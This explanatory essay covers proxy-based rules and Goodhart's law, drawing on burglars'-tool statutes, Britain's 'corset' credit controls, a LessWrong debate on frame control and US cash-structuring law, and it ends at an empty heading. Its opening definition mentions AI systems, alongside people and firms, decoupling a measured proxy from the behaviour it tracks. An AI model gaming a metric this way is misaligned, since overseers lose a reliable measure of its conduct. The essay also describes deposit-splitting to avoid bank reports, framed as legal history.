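# How people and AI systems adapt to rules based on proxy measures

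## Rules that use a proxy, and Goodhart's law

Many rules ban, measure or reward something that tends to accompany the harm they exist to prevent and is easier to observe, such as a speed, a sum of money, a test score or a crowbar in the boot of a car. This observable feature is a *proxy*, and the harmful conduct is the *target behaviour*. A proxy is useful because it is a *correlate* of the target behaviour, meaning that it is more common where the behaviour is present than where it is absent. But people who know the rule can react to it. A *targeted agent* is a person, firm or AI system that engages in the target behaviour, or would, and gains by escaping the rule. Such an agent can often change the proxy while carrying on as before, which is called *decoupling*. Once enough agents have done this, an inspector who looks at the proxy learns little about the target behaviour.

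Lawyers and economists came to this problem separately. Criminal lawyers have mostly asked whom such rules catch by mistake, while economists, and later AI researchers, have asked why the measure stops working.

### Possession of burglars' tools

Burglary is hard to prove, so many jurisdictions also punish the possession of burglary tools. Bystranowski and Mungan (2021) show in *Proxy Crimes* that these laws vary considerably. Some list the forbidden tools. New York's covers anything commonly used for burglary, so prosecutors there have been able to win a conviction for possessing a screwdriver. Some statutes require proof that the owner meant to burgle someone, and others only that the owner knew the tools were there. In every version, possessing the tools harms nobody, and the legislature bans it to catch burglars.

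This helps a legislature in several ways. Prosecutors need to prove only possession, and police can step in before a break-in. Burglary also becomes harder, since a burglar must either risk arrest on the way to the house or do without the crowbar. Some proxies also give the public clearer instructions. Under a ban on dangerous driving, drivers must decide what is dangerous based largely on their opinion of their own skill, but they can check a speedometer against a limit of 55 miles an hour.

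The drawback is *over-inclusion*, which means that a rule also covers people who do not engage in the target behaviour. In *Benton v. United States*, a 1956 case from Washington, police searched the boot of a car and found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw, a knotted rope, and a brace and bit. Under the local statute, possessing these tools was enough for a conviction unless the owner could account for them. Judge Bazelon reversed the conviction on appeal, reasoning that so many of these objects have lawful uses that possession gives no rational ground for presuming a criminal purpose. Possession of opium or lottery tickets might give such a ground, he reasoned, because people who held those generally did so for illicit ends.

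The opposite error is *under-inclusion*, where a rule misses people who engage in the target behaviour, such as a burglar who gets in through an open window or a driver who drives dangerously at 40. Both errors exist when a rule takes effect, and adaptation can make both worse. If burglars learn to leave their crowbars at home, the ban misses more burglars, and the people police still find with crowbars are increasingly likely to be carpenters.

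Bystranowski and Mungan reserve the term *proxy crime* for something narrower than an over-inclusive offence, since a large share of all offences, perhaps most, are over-inclusive to some degree. In their definition, a proxy crime is conduct that is harmless, or at least not wrong in itself, which the state punishes in order to reduce the harm from some other activity, and which society would otherwise have no reason to discourage. Drunk driving falls outside the definition. A driver over the alcohol limit may get home safely, but such driving does harm on average with no further crime involved, whereas a crowbar does none until somebody breaks in. (Whether a state may justly punish harmless conduct at all is a dispute of its own.)

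Bystranowski and Mungan, following the legal scholars William Stuntz and Richard McAdams, describe two ways to write such an offence. Suppose a crime consists of elements A, B and C, and C is hard to prove. The legislature can delete C and punish A and B alone. Or it can punish separate conduct, D, E and F, that people who commit ABC often engage in as well. Deleting C still covers every case of ABC, because each is also a case of AB. Substituting DEF relies on a habit that people who commit ABC can change.

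That difference runs through the three types into which Bystranowski and Mungan sort most proxy crimes:

- Conduct that helps the wrong beforehand. Burglars' tools belong here, and so does possession of a large quantity of a drug, say more than 28 grams of cocaine, as a proxy for dealing.
- Conduct that follows the wrong and makes it pay better or harder to detect. Their main example is the American offence of moving more than $10,000 in cash across the border without reporting it.
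- Conduct that is a more general description of the wrong. An official who accepts an illegal gratuity commits what amounts to bribery without the element that prosecutors find hardest to prove, the favour in return.

Carrying a large stock is convenient for a drug dealer but not necessary, and a dealer who fears the possession offence can make more trips with smaller bags. A criminal who wants to take cash abroad to spend can likewise leave it at home. Some offenders will drop the proxy in this way and continue the crime, while others will find that the crime is no longer profitable and stop, which is the deterrence the legislature hoped for. How many respond in each way depends on the *cost of giving up*, which is what a targeted agent loses by dropping or altering a feature while continuing the target behaviour.

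An official can hide a gift but cannot take a bribe without accepting one. A ban on gratuities is general enough to cover every bribe, but for the same reason it also covers an official who accepts a present from a grateful citizen and gives nothing in return. This fits a wider suspicion that the proxies that still track misconduct after people adapt are the ones whose banning would most harm a society.

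A disclosure offence can be a proxy for an earlier wrong. A company that has dumped pollutants illegally, for example, is more likely than others to break the rules on environmental record-keeping. But it cannot simply start keeping honest records, because they would expose the dumping. Bystranowski and Mungan expect such offenders either to commit both offences or to give up both. The timing of the proxy conduct therefore does not settle whether the proxy will hold, which depends on whether the offender can manage without that conduct.

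### Goodhart's law

The best-known general statement of the problem comes from central banking. In July 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia published it the following year and lists it as containing the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The law is that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law* (Takeda and Ueda, 2005), a study of Japanese money data, cites this wording to the original page. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart says he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of academic articles.

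The Sydney paper, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), was about Britain's troubled experience with a 1971 reform called Competition and Credit Control. According to the Bank of England's *A transactions demand for money*, the evidence at the end of the 1960s had seemed to show a stable demand for money. The amount of money people held appeared to depend reliably on a few variables, such as incomes and interest rates. When that relation is stable, a central bank can use the money stock as a guide to spending and try to set policy by it.

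Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, a memoir of the reform, explains how the relation broke down. Until 1971 the big clearing banks ran a cartel that pegged both the rate they charged on loans and the rate they paid on deposits. The gap between the two was constant, so no statistical study of those years could have detected its effect. The reform ended both the cartel and official ceilings on lending. Banks then competed for market share by raising deposit rates and holding down lending rates. The gap narrowed, and at times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative, so a company could borrow from one bank, deposit the money with another at a higher rate and keep the difference. These transactions increased M3, the broad measure of money that counts cash and bank deposits, but had little significance for the real economy. M1, a narrower measure, stayed close to what the earlier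 equations implied.

One of the authorities' own instruments made things worse. They could call for "special deposits", which required banks to place funds at the Bank of England and was supposed to leave them with less money to lend. The banks made up the shortfall by bidding harder for deposits, which narrowed the gap further and made the round trip more profitable. Companies took the profit without needing to deceive the Bank, and a regularity that had held under one set of rules stopped holding when the rules changed.

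### The corset, 1973 to 1980

The remedy Britain tried next is a clearer case of decoupling. The Sydney paper is about a different episode, although Goodhart had a large part in this one too. In November 1973 the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, passed on a demand from the prime minister, Edward Heath, for a way to slow monetary growth without raising interest rates further. Within days Goodhart wrote a memorandum that compared four direct controls and favoured a levy on the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits.

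The designer of this rule predicted the decoupling before the rule existed. According to the memorandum, which Goodhart prints in full in the memoir, frustrated borrowers would respond to any of the four controls by turning to other sources of credit if they could, and most companies could. The controls would therefore have "mainly a cosmetic effect". Goodhart thought their main purpose was presentational anyway, to reduce the recorded growth of money without necessarily affecting the real economy.

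The Bank of England announced the scheme on 17 December 1973. It soon became known as the corset, a nickname from Gilbert Wood, who meant an external constraint that conceals internal flab. A review that the Bank published in March 1982, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, describes how it worked. The Bank limited how fast each bank's interest-bearing sterling deposits could grow, at first to 8% over six months. A bank that exceeded its limit had to lodge money at the Bank of England and earned no interest on it. The amount rose in steps, and from November 1974 it was 5% of any excess up to 3% over the limit, 25% of the part between 3% and 5%, and 50% of the rest. A bank with a limit of £1,000 million and deposits of £1,060 million would thus have lodged £11.5 million (1.5 plus 5 plus 5), while still paying interest on the full £1,060 million. The Bank switched the scheme on three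 times, for about fourteen months starting in December 1973, nine months starting in November 1976 and two years starting in June 1978.

The target behaviour was excessive growth of money and credit, and the proxy was one item on each bank's balance sheet. The most visible way round the limit used an old instrument, the commercial bill. Ordinarily a bank takes a deposit and lends it to a company, and the deposit counts towards the limit. Under the corset, the company could instead issue a bill, a promise to pay on a fixed date. The bank would "accept" the bill, meaning it guaranteed payment, and an investor who might otherwise have held a deposit would buy it. The company got its money, and the investor got an asset about as safe and as easy to sell as a bank's own certificate of deposit. But the bank had only a contingent liability, which was not included in the deposits covered by the levy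 or in sterling M3, the version of broad money for which the government set targets from December 1976. The Bank said that for some corporate customers the switch came "at minimal cost".

Market participants called the stock of such bills outside the banking system the "bill leak". They could estimate it from published figures, so the decoupling left a numerical record:

| Corset period | Bill leak beforehand | High point | Afterwards |
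|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | £350 million | £500 million | £320 million (late 1976) |
| November 1976 to August 1977 | £320 million | £430 million | £150 million (early 1978) |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £150 million (early 1978) | almost £2,700 million | under £500 million |

Banks also shifted business to the discount houses, specialist money-market firms outside the scheme. Small banks, which were exempt, grew disproportionately fast in the third period. Some banks may have persuaded customers to borrow elsewhere on the one day a month when the count took place. Banks also seem to have built up deposits when they expected a new corset, to start from a higher base. Between July 1977 and June 1978, when the scheme was not in force, the deposits it had covered grew by 21% while sterling M3 grew by 14%. The Bank responded by backdating the base period. It had no comparable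 remedy after October 1979, when the government abolished exchange controls and British residents became free to deposit and borrow sterling at banks abroad. The Governor asked British banks not to book business offshore, but the request did not and could not cover foreign banks.

In its review, the Bank considered counting the bills too, but rejected the idea. With bills under control, large companies might have lent directly to one another or issued bills without a bank's guarantee, and nobody would have had good figures for either. The bill leak was measurable, and analysts routinely added it back to produce an "adjusted" sterling M3. The Bank also suspected that, however money was defined, markets could develop close substitutes for it once a government restricted it.

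The Bank of England announced in its *Credit control notice* (1980), dated 26 March, that the scheme would end that June. The hidden lending then reappeared in the banking figures. In the month to mid-July, the bill leak fell by £1,000 million and private-sector deposits rose by £3,000 million. Sterling M3 grew by more than 5% that month and by more than 7% in three months, when the official target for the period to April 1980 had been 7% to 11% a year. If £3,000 million was a little over 5% of sterling M3, the bill leak at its peak was roughly 5% of the total. The authorities found it very hard to tell how much of the jump was old business returning to the banks and how much was new growth. In its annual report, the Bank of England (1980) acknowledged that the corset had diverted a substantial amount of lending away from the usual channels, so that the recorded rise in money significantly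 understated the actual rise.

The corset probably had some of its intended effect. The Bank judged it largely effective in discouraging round trips and containing large interest-bearing deposits, which were its designers' aims in 1973. Few banks paid much in penalties until 1980, but that could mean either that they restrained their growth or that they found ways around the control. Each activation came alongside other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts, so nobody can say what money growth would have been without it. The table also gives some support to the Bank's view that a temporary control can work for a while because substitutes take time and money to set up, since the leak became large only in the third and longest period. That comparison is weak, though, because demand for credit happened to slacken during the first two.

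### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's sentence covers both the round trips of 1973 and the bill leak of 1980, although their mechanisms differ. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's model, a regulator has a goal, $G$, but does not know enough to act on it directly, so relies on a metric, $M$. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relation between $G$ and $M$.

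- *Regressional*: the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so the cases with the highest scores owe part of their score to luck and are worth less than they appear.
- *Extremal*: selection on the metric pushes the system into a range where the old relation no longer applies, as a formula for wind speed at low altitude fails above a certain height.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when someone uses wind measurements to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.
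- *Adversarial*: an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the breakdown.

These often occur together. Britain's trouble after 1971 looks like a mixture, since the regulator itself intervened by calling for special deposits, while other people made the round trips.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial kind according to whether the regulator gives the agent an incentive. Suppose there is none, and the regulator merely uses a metric to choose among options. The agent can still arrange the options in advance. They name their model of this after Campbell's law. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, warned that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the very process it was meant to track. In the model, the regulator's goal and metric are $G_R$ and $M_R$,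 and the agent's are $G_A$ and $M_A$:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

Here $X$ is whatever raises the regulator's metric without serving the regulator's goal. The agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen, then favours states of the world in which $M_A$ is high. If $X$ is independent of the goals and averages zero, $M_A$ is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, $G_A$, across all possible states. (The paper doesn't specify the average, but the result requires it to be zero.) However, the regulator keeps only the states with a high $M_R$, and these tend to have a high $X$. Among these states, a high $M_A$ goes with a high $G_A$, so the agent uses the regulator's selection to advance its own goal.

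Suppose a funding body wants good research and ranks projects by the number of publications they will yield. Here $X$ is the padding that raises the number. A laboratory that wants easy work proposes projects that are both easy to do and easy to pad. The funding body picks these projects because of the padding, and so it funds easy work.

Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell seems to have discovered the problem before Goodhart. Manheim notes that Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was concerned with statistical inferences that fail when the rules change. The version many people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

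In the other adversarial case, the regulator does attach a reward or penalty to the metric. If the agent's original goal was $G_{A_0}$, its new goal is

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

so the agent now cares about the metric as well as about whatever it cared about before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which British officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras in order to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves call the episode "supposed". Its history is doubtful, so the story is useful as a label for the mechanism and worthless as evidence that the mechanism is common.

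The agent looks for another cause, $Y$, of the metric, one that the regulator either never observed or saw only at a constant level. In the cobra story, $Y$ is cobra farming. While nobody farms cobras, the number of dead ones is a fair measure of how many wild ones hunters have removed. The bounty gives people a reason to farm cobras, and the count then rises with no fall in the wild population. Manheim and Garrabrant add a variant in which the agent changes no new variable and only selects very hard among existing options, until regressional or extremal effects make the metric unreliable.

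The corset fits the cobra model with the sign reversed, because the Bank charged for a high metric instead of paying for one. $Y$ was the use of bank-guaranteed bills in place of deposits, which had stayed at a few hundred million pounds while neither side had much reason to prefer bills. The equations leave out how difficult or expensive it is for the agent to change $Y$, which varies enormously between rules. A company treasurer in 1979 could swap a loan for a bill at almost no cost, while an official who wants bribes cannot take them without taking gifts.

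## Banning the signs of manipulation in an online community

A comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, contains the clearest statement of the suspicion that surviving proxies tend to be the ones a society would be most harmed by banning. In the early 2020s, the forum's members argued about "frame control", a kind of manipulation that is hard to see while it is happening, and about which traits people should treat as warning signs of it. Nobody proposed a formal ban, but if people lose trust, invitations and friends for showing a warning sign, the effect is much like an informal rule against that trait.

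### What "frame control" meant

In this debate, a *frame* is the set of assumptions a person brings to a conversation, such as what matters, which questions are worth asking and what the conversation is for. People try to change each other's frames all the time, by arguing, recommending, pressing or insulting. The writer Aella, whose post started the debate, used "frame control" for cases where someone takes on another person's assumptions without noticing. She excluded open attempts, even nasty ones, because the target can see them coming.

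Aella's main example was her abusive father. When he ordered her to end all contact with her best friend, she was angry. In his frame, her anger was a sign of sin, so she felt guilty about it and worked hard to suppress it. Each remark that builds such a frame can look ordinary, and a victim who repeats one to an outsider sounds silly. Aella also asked readers to judge by effects and ignore intent, since many people who build such frames believe their own justifications.

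Because the harm is so hard to point to, Aella listed more than a dozen warning signs. One is "finger-trap" beliefs, which get stronger when someone resists them. A follower who starts to doubt the leader, for example, has already learned that doubters are just afraid of the leader's power. Frame controllers may also ask questions that permit only one answer, or respond to a criticism by investigating the critic. They tend to have status and power, and they don't laugh nervously or give small signals that they might come round to the listener's view. Aella added a shorter list of reassuring signs, the first of which was that a person gives you power over them, for instance by wanting your approval. She warned that the signs on both lists were only pointers.

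The signs about manner drew the sharpest objections. One commenter pointed out that they fit a person who responds to evidence and ignores social pressure just as well as a person bent on domination. Said Achmiz, a long-standing member who helps maintain several of the community's websites, thought that Aella had the first warning sign and the first reassuring sign backwards. He thought that wanting the approval of someone you have just met looked like insecurity, and that a disagreeable personality was the best protection against the abuse she described. If he is right, a community that learns to distrust disagreeable people loses some of its protection against abuse. Aella replied that she might have put the point badly but stood by it, because she knew many accomplished people who were not submissive and still showed vulnerability in small ways.

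### Raemon's guru

In *Tabooing “Frame Control”* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon tried to clear up confusion about the phrase. On LessWrong, tabooing a word means not using it for a while so that everyone has to say what they mean. Raemon thought “frame control” was loaded and easy to use as a weapon. He split it into five things a person might do: have a frame, present it confidently, keep insisting on it when others prefer their own, change someone else's frame without their noticing, or threaten people who don't accept it. He thought people who complain of frame control mostly mean the insistence or the covert change.

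Of his seven examples, the manipulative guru caused the most trouble. The guru has an immediate, confident answer to every doubt you raise, but the answers don't feel quite right. Over time you stop arguing, or you argue only about the questions the guru considers important. Years later you may notice that the guru kept changing the subject, equivocating, or taking things for granted without explaining them. Meanwhile, the guru may have implied that you were stupid to disagree, and you knew you could lose your place in the group if you did.

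A critic in the comments argued that some of the behavior in this portrait is clearly bad, such as implied insults, the threat of exclusion and cutting people off from their friends, but that none of it is frame control. The critic was almost certainly Achmiz, since he repeats as his own the objections Achmiz had made to Aella's post. He considered the rest of the behavior neutral. Anyone who has thought seriously about a subject and discussed it with intelligent people will have answers ready, he argued, and he asked whether the guru was supposed to feign doubt. He wanted a post that actually did without the term and asked what leads people to use it, and he grew impatient and wrote one himself, as a comment.

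### The argument about remaining correlates

Achmiz's comment starts from the usual reasons for banning a proxy, which are that the target behaviour is hard to define or hard to detect before it does serious harm. Such a ban makes sense only if the proxy correlates with the target behaviour strongly enough for the prevention to justify the effort of enforcement, and if the proxy is not so valuable that losing it is worse than tolerating the target behaviour.

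The comment gives three examples:

- Legislatures ban switchblades on the theory that only people who plan to stab someone will want one, though a switchblade is no more dangerous than any other knife.
- They forbid bank accounts under assumed names because such accounts make fraud easier, though a false name by itself harms nobody.
- Police who stop a driver for any reason measure the driver's blood alcohol, though what the public cares about is how badly the person drives.

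These rules would hold up very differently once people adapted to them, which the comment does not discuss. Someone set on a stabbing can use a kitchen knife instead and lose almost nothing. A fraudster who gives up a false name loses more and has to find another way to hide, perhaps by paying a stranger to open the account. Drivers who stay sober to pass the test have removed one cause of bad driving, so in that case changing the proxy usually changes the target behaviour somewhat too.

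Like the man with the kitchen knife, manipulators want to avoid detection, and they are good at adjusting how they come across. If a community starts to distrust some harmless trait, manipulators have a strong incentive to drop it, which is adversarial Goodhart in a social setting. The community can then rely only on *remaining correlates*, the features that still accompany the target behaviour after people have adapted.

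According to the comment, the ideal scenario for manipulators is that the community cannot ban any remaining correlate of manipulation without doing more harm than the manipulation does. These correlates would be traits that are desirable in themselves, or that belong to people the community admires and wants to keep admiring. Achmiz writes, with some sarcasm, that this is how a community learns that having answers to questions about your ideas, being independent-minded, and not seeking the approval of others are red flags.

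So far this describes what manipulators would like, but it doesn't show that they tend to get it. Part of the reason they do is probably that people gain influence through traits others admire. A guru who fumbles questions and visibly craves approval will attract few followers, so confidence and ready answers are hard for a manipulator to give up. The community also acts readily against traits it doesn't mind losing and protects the ones it prizes. The traits that remain common among manipulators are therefore likely to be ones that they need and that the community was unwilling to ban.

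Achmiz also argues that when an admired trait comes under suspicion, people who want to bring down high-status members gain a respectable way to do it, even where those members deserve their status. Achmiz compares this to a coalition of "baptists and bootleggers". Economists use the phrase for cases like a ban on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists support out of conviction and bootleggers support because it brings them customers. Here, some people want to stop manipulation and find the trait's good reputation an obstacle, while others simply want the trait to be less admired.

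Anyone who objects then has two bad options. Agreeing that ready answers are suspect concedes something harmful, and it lowers the objector's own standing if they have ready answers too. Defending the trait seems to obstruct the effort against manipulators, and Achmiz admits that it does. He compares this to strong encryption on phones. Wanting a phone that the police cannot open is some evidence of crime, and such phones make it harder for well-meaning officers to catch criminals, but they also protect honest citizens from agencies that would violate their rights.

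### A worked example

Nobody in the debate counted how many manipulators or honest people have ready answers, but invented numbers can show how the argument works and what it depends on. Suppose a community of 1,000 people contains 50 manipulators, and three features are more common among them than among the other 950. Feature A might be a stock phrase of flattery, B a habit of meeting newcomers alone, and C a confident answer to every question.

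| Feature | Offenders who show it | Others who show it | Offenders as a share of all who show it | Cost to an offender of giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 19 | 68% | 1 |
| B | 35 | 95 | 27% | 3 |
| C | 45 | 380 | 11% | 20 |

The offence is worth 12 to an offender, in the same units as the costs. The community bans all three features, and the expected penalty (the size of the penalty times the chance of getting it) is 5 for each banned feature a person keeps showing. Suppose too that an offender who quits no longer needs any of the features and can drop them at no cost.

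Before the ban, A looks like much the best proxy, since 40 of the 59 people who show it are offenders. Now take an offender who shows all three features, as at least 20 of the 50 must, given these counts. Dropping A costs 1 and dropping B costs 3, both less than the penalty of 5, so the offender drops them. Dropping C would cost 20, so the offender keeps C and accepts the penalty. The gain from the offence is now

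$$12 - 1 - 3 - 5 = 3$$

which is still positive, so the offender carries on. Offenders who started with fewer of the features have lost less and carry on too. The ban has stopped nobody. No offender shows A or B any longer, and if the others haven't changed their habits, everyone who does show A or B is innocent. C is the only remaining correlate, and almost nine in ten of the people who show it are innocent as well.

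The community could raise the penalty on C. After dropping A and B, this offender has 8 left to gain, so an expected penalty above 8 makes the offence unprofitable. But the penalty also falls on the 380 others who show C. Offenders who never showed A or B have the full 12 to gain, so the penalty must be just above 12 to stop all 45 offenders who show C. If none of the 380 changes their behaviour, their penalties total about 4,560, or about 101 for each offender stopped. The ban would then prevent more harm than it causes only if the offence does more than eight times as much harm as it is worth to the offender. Some of the 380 would no doubt stop giving confident answers to avoid the penalty, and the community would lose those answers.

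These results depend heavily on which features exist. Suppose 45 offenders and 19 others also show a feature D, which costs an offender 20 to give up. D is as hard for offenders to drop as C and as rare among everyone else as A. At the start, 70% of the people who show D are offenders, and this stays true under a ban with a penalty of 5, because giving up D costs more than that. If the community bans D alone, with an expected penalty just above 12, all 45 offenders who show it stop offending. The penalty falls on 19 innocent people, compared with 380 under a ban on C. The claim about remaining correlates therefore holds only where features like D are missing or the community has already used them.

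### Looking for feature D

A community has quite plausibly already banned the signs that best identify manipulators. Most communities act against open threats, theft and outright lies, which are rare among honest people and hard to give up for anyone who depends on them. The offenders who needed these methods have mostly left or stopped, so the better signs no longer distinguish anyone, and people end up arguing about confident manners. If so, the claim applies to the cases that good rules leave behind and gives no reason to doubt those rules.

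It is harder to say whether features like D are missing. In the thread, Achmiz himself proposed something that looks like one: a guru accepts your correction, but the next day tells other people the same wrong thing. An honest person might do this once out of forgetfulness but would be unlikely to make a habit of it, and a guru whose standing depends on the error cannot easily stop repeating it. Another commenter described the "NXIVM flip", named after a cult in which, by several accounts, members who complained were told that the complaint revealed a flaw in themselves. A leader who had to answer complaints on their merits would lose a good deal of protection. Some of Aella's own signs, such as finger-trap beliefs and questions with forced answers, also look more like D than C, and the objections to her list were mostly about other items.

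Such patterns are hard to observe, because only someone who hears both conversations can know that the guru repeated the error. If witnesses catch it one time in ten, an expected penalty of 12 requires an actual penalty of 120. A forum or a group of friends may have no penalty that large, since the heaviest they can impose is exclusion.

LessWrong's moderators faced a related problem in April 2023, when they dealt with a long conflict between Achmiz and another prominent member, Duncan Sabien. The complaints were about how the two argued and what they wanted from the forum, not about cult-like manipulation. In *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)*, Raemon described both as fairly law-abiding people who pushed hard for their own idea of a good forum within the moderators' limits. The default rules suited members who mean well and slip up on a bad day, and he found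 it hard to write rules that would hold up against members who pushed in this way. He considered a sitewide rule against the kind of commenting that annoyed people, but doubted that it would do more good than harm, because it would catch too many others. The moderators instead suspended both men until they agreed to change their behaviour or accept limits on it.

The notice also contains something close to a real feature C. Raemon valued Achmiz's resistance to fashionable ideas because such ideas sometimes have no substance. He would have preferred that resistance without the drawn-out disputes, but was prepared to accept both. One commenter in that discussion objected even to a policy against misrepresenting opponents' views. The commenter argued that whether a summary is unfair is so disputable in practice that moderators have no good proxy for unfairness, and that enforcing the policy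 without one would do damage however worthy the aim.

### The case for naming warning signs anyway

Aella expected her list to stop working, because frame controllers would use it as "an instruction manual to become less visible", and the harm would take less visible forms as people came to disapprove of each habit they could see. She published it anyway because she thought frame control does its damage while the target is unaware of it. Someone who recognises the moves can treat them like ordinary attempts at persuasion, and may even stay friends with the person who makes them, though she thought this very difficult. A list can therefore help readers even if it is useless to moderators.

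The reader also needs less certainty than the moderator. In the worked example, C is a terrible basis for a ban, but a person who shows it is about twelve times as likely to be an offender as a person who doesn't (11%, against 5 in 575). A newcomer who meets a stranger with an answer for everything might sensibly wait a few months before lending the stranger money or moving into the group's house. If the stranger is honest, the delay does little harm to either of them. But if everyone takes the same precaution, the 380 innocent people who show C face suspicion everywhere they go, which is not so different from a ban. One of Aella's commenters suggested treating a new label as a hypothesis, so that members may ask whether something is frame control, but calling it that doesn't settle the argument.

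Vocabulary also matters for people who have already been hurt. Raemon observed in the comments on his post that successful manipulation is hard to describe almost by definition, since manipulators work where their targets cannot see or clearly explain what is happening. Another commenter added that people who try to describe such an experience immediately will usually choose the wrong words, and that listeners can then dismiss the whole complaint by criticising the wording. Even a poor shared term gives both sides a way to start discussing it. Achmiz's demand that people name specific behaviour is reasonable when a community is deciding whether to exclude someone, but it is a lot to ask of a person who is still working out what happened.

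Manipulators also may not adapt as thoroughly as the argument assumes. Aella thought that many of them don't know what they are doing. The LessWrong post *Enemies vs Malefactors*, which credits her with much of its central idea, holds that harmful people often have no explicit malicious intent, and recommends that communities defend themselves anyway and look more at patterns of harm than at motives. People who don't know they are manipulating anyone have no reason to study a list of warning signs and drop the ones that are easy to drop, so a feature like A may stay informative for longer than in the worked example. But people can learn what works on others without noticing, and a habit that starts to put listeners off may fade without any plan to hide it. Nobody in the debate had evidence on how fast either kind of adaptation happens, though a field experiment in Kenya measured how hard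 it is for people to change their behaviour in a very different setting.

Signs may also be more useful in combination. When Achmiz asked whose fault it was that the guru's followers stopped arguing, one commenter granted that every item he had called neutral was socially acceptable on its own, but argued that friends and mentors owe each other more than strangers do. They should help the other person speak up when something feels wrong and consider alternatives. In the commenter's view, a guru who never claims to care about his followers may argue as he likes, but one who keeps assuring them that he has their best interests at heart, and then argues only on his own terms, is exploiting them. Achmiz answered that caring about people does not mean taking over their responsibility to think for themselves.

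If the commenter is right, several features like C might together come closer to D. Many honest people are confident and many promise to look after others, but fewer do both while steering their listeners away from every alternative. A guru who dropped any part of the combination would also risk losing followers. Those who stayed for the promise of care might leave without it, and those who heard the alternatives might prefer them.

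## Cash deposits kept below the reporting threshold

The size of a cash deposit can be measured exactly, and the United States has used it as a proxy for possible crime since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Congress was responding to criminals' growing use of banks, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Drug dealers and tax evaders often hold a lot of cash that they eventually want to deposit, so banks must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day to the government. The threshold was $10,000 in the 1980s and was still $10,000 in 2017, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration.

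Under the reporting rule, a customer may deposit any amount of cash, and the bank files the report. Task forces of federal, state and local agencies then go through the data to choose cases. Honest customers lose very little, so the rule is a much gentler use of a proxy than a ban on crowbars.

The rule was also easy to evade. Someone with $18,000 in cash could buy a $9,000 cashier's cheque at each of two banks, and neither bank would file a report. This is called *structuring*, and here it takes one extra trip to a bank. In one case that reached a federal appeals court in 1983, the defendant had turned about $185,200 into roughly 21 cheques, each for less than $10,000 and some under false names.

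At that time no statute mentioned structuring. Prosecutors used a general law against concealing facts from the government, and some appeals courts accepted this. Others held that customers had no duty to avoid splitting their transactions, so in parts of the country a launderer could legally deposit a fortune in amounts below the reporting threshold.

### A second proxy

Congress closed the gap in 1986 by making structuring a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors, describes the change as a response to the laundering of drug money through split cash transactions. The offence depends on purpose, so the person with two $9,000 cheques commits it only if they split the money to prevent a report. Someone who splits $2,000 into four parts does not commit it, because the full amount would not have required a report.

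Structuring, or splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank report, is a proxy crime because the splitting itself harms nobody. Investigators infer from a pattern of deposits that someone meant to avoid the report, and the legislature assumed that people who do this tend to be hiding a crime. Either inference can be wrong. A restaurant may deposit $9,000 every evening because that is what it takes in each day, and a shopkeeper with no crime to hide may split deposits because he fears a tax audit.

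The second kind of failure reached the Supreme Court in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at a Reno casino in October 1988. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each. When one bank told Ratzlaf and his wife that buying two cheques together would have to be reported, they cancelled the purchase. The government never argued that the cash came from crime. It told the Court that Ratzlaf had repeatedly left gambling income off his tax returns, but it had not prosecuted him for that.

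A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who broke it "willfully". The majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew banks had to report large cash transactions. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that structuring is not so obviously wicked that anyone who does it must know it is a crime. Her example was a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of an audit. She added that other people might fear that bank reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The government's lawyer conceded that the business owner could be prosecuted.

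Ginsburg also cited an example the Court had used in 1873, when cheques for $20 or more carried a two-cent stamp duty. A person could legally avoid the duty by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought the comparison failed because avoiding tax law's many thresholds is an accepted part of the system, whereas preventing a report deprives the government of the information the rule exists to collect. He also doubted that the business owner in Ginsburg's other example would be guilty if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits.

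According to the Department of Justice, the decision ended many pending cases, because agents had generally not gathered evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, and it led many people already convicted to petition the courts. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence, effective 23 September 1994. Since then, prosecutors have needed to prove only that the defendant knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. The Treasury had proposed in 1988 that banks warn customers about the offence, but it withdrew the proposal the next year. A customer could therefore easily learn from a teller that deposits above $10,000 required a form without learning that avoiding the form was a crime.

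### What the seizures caught

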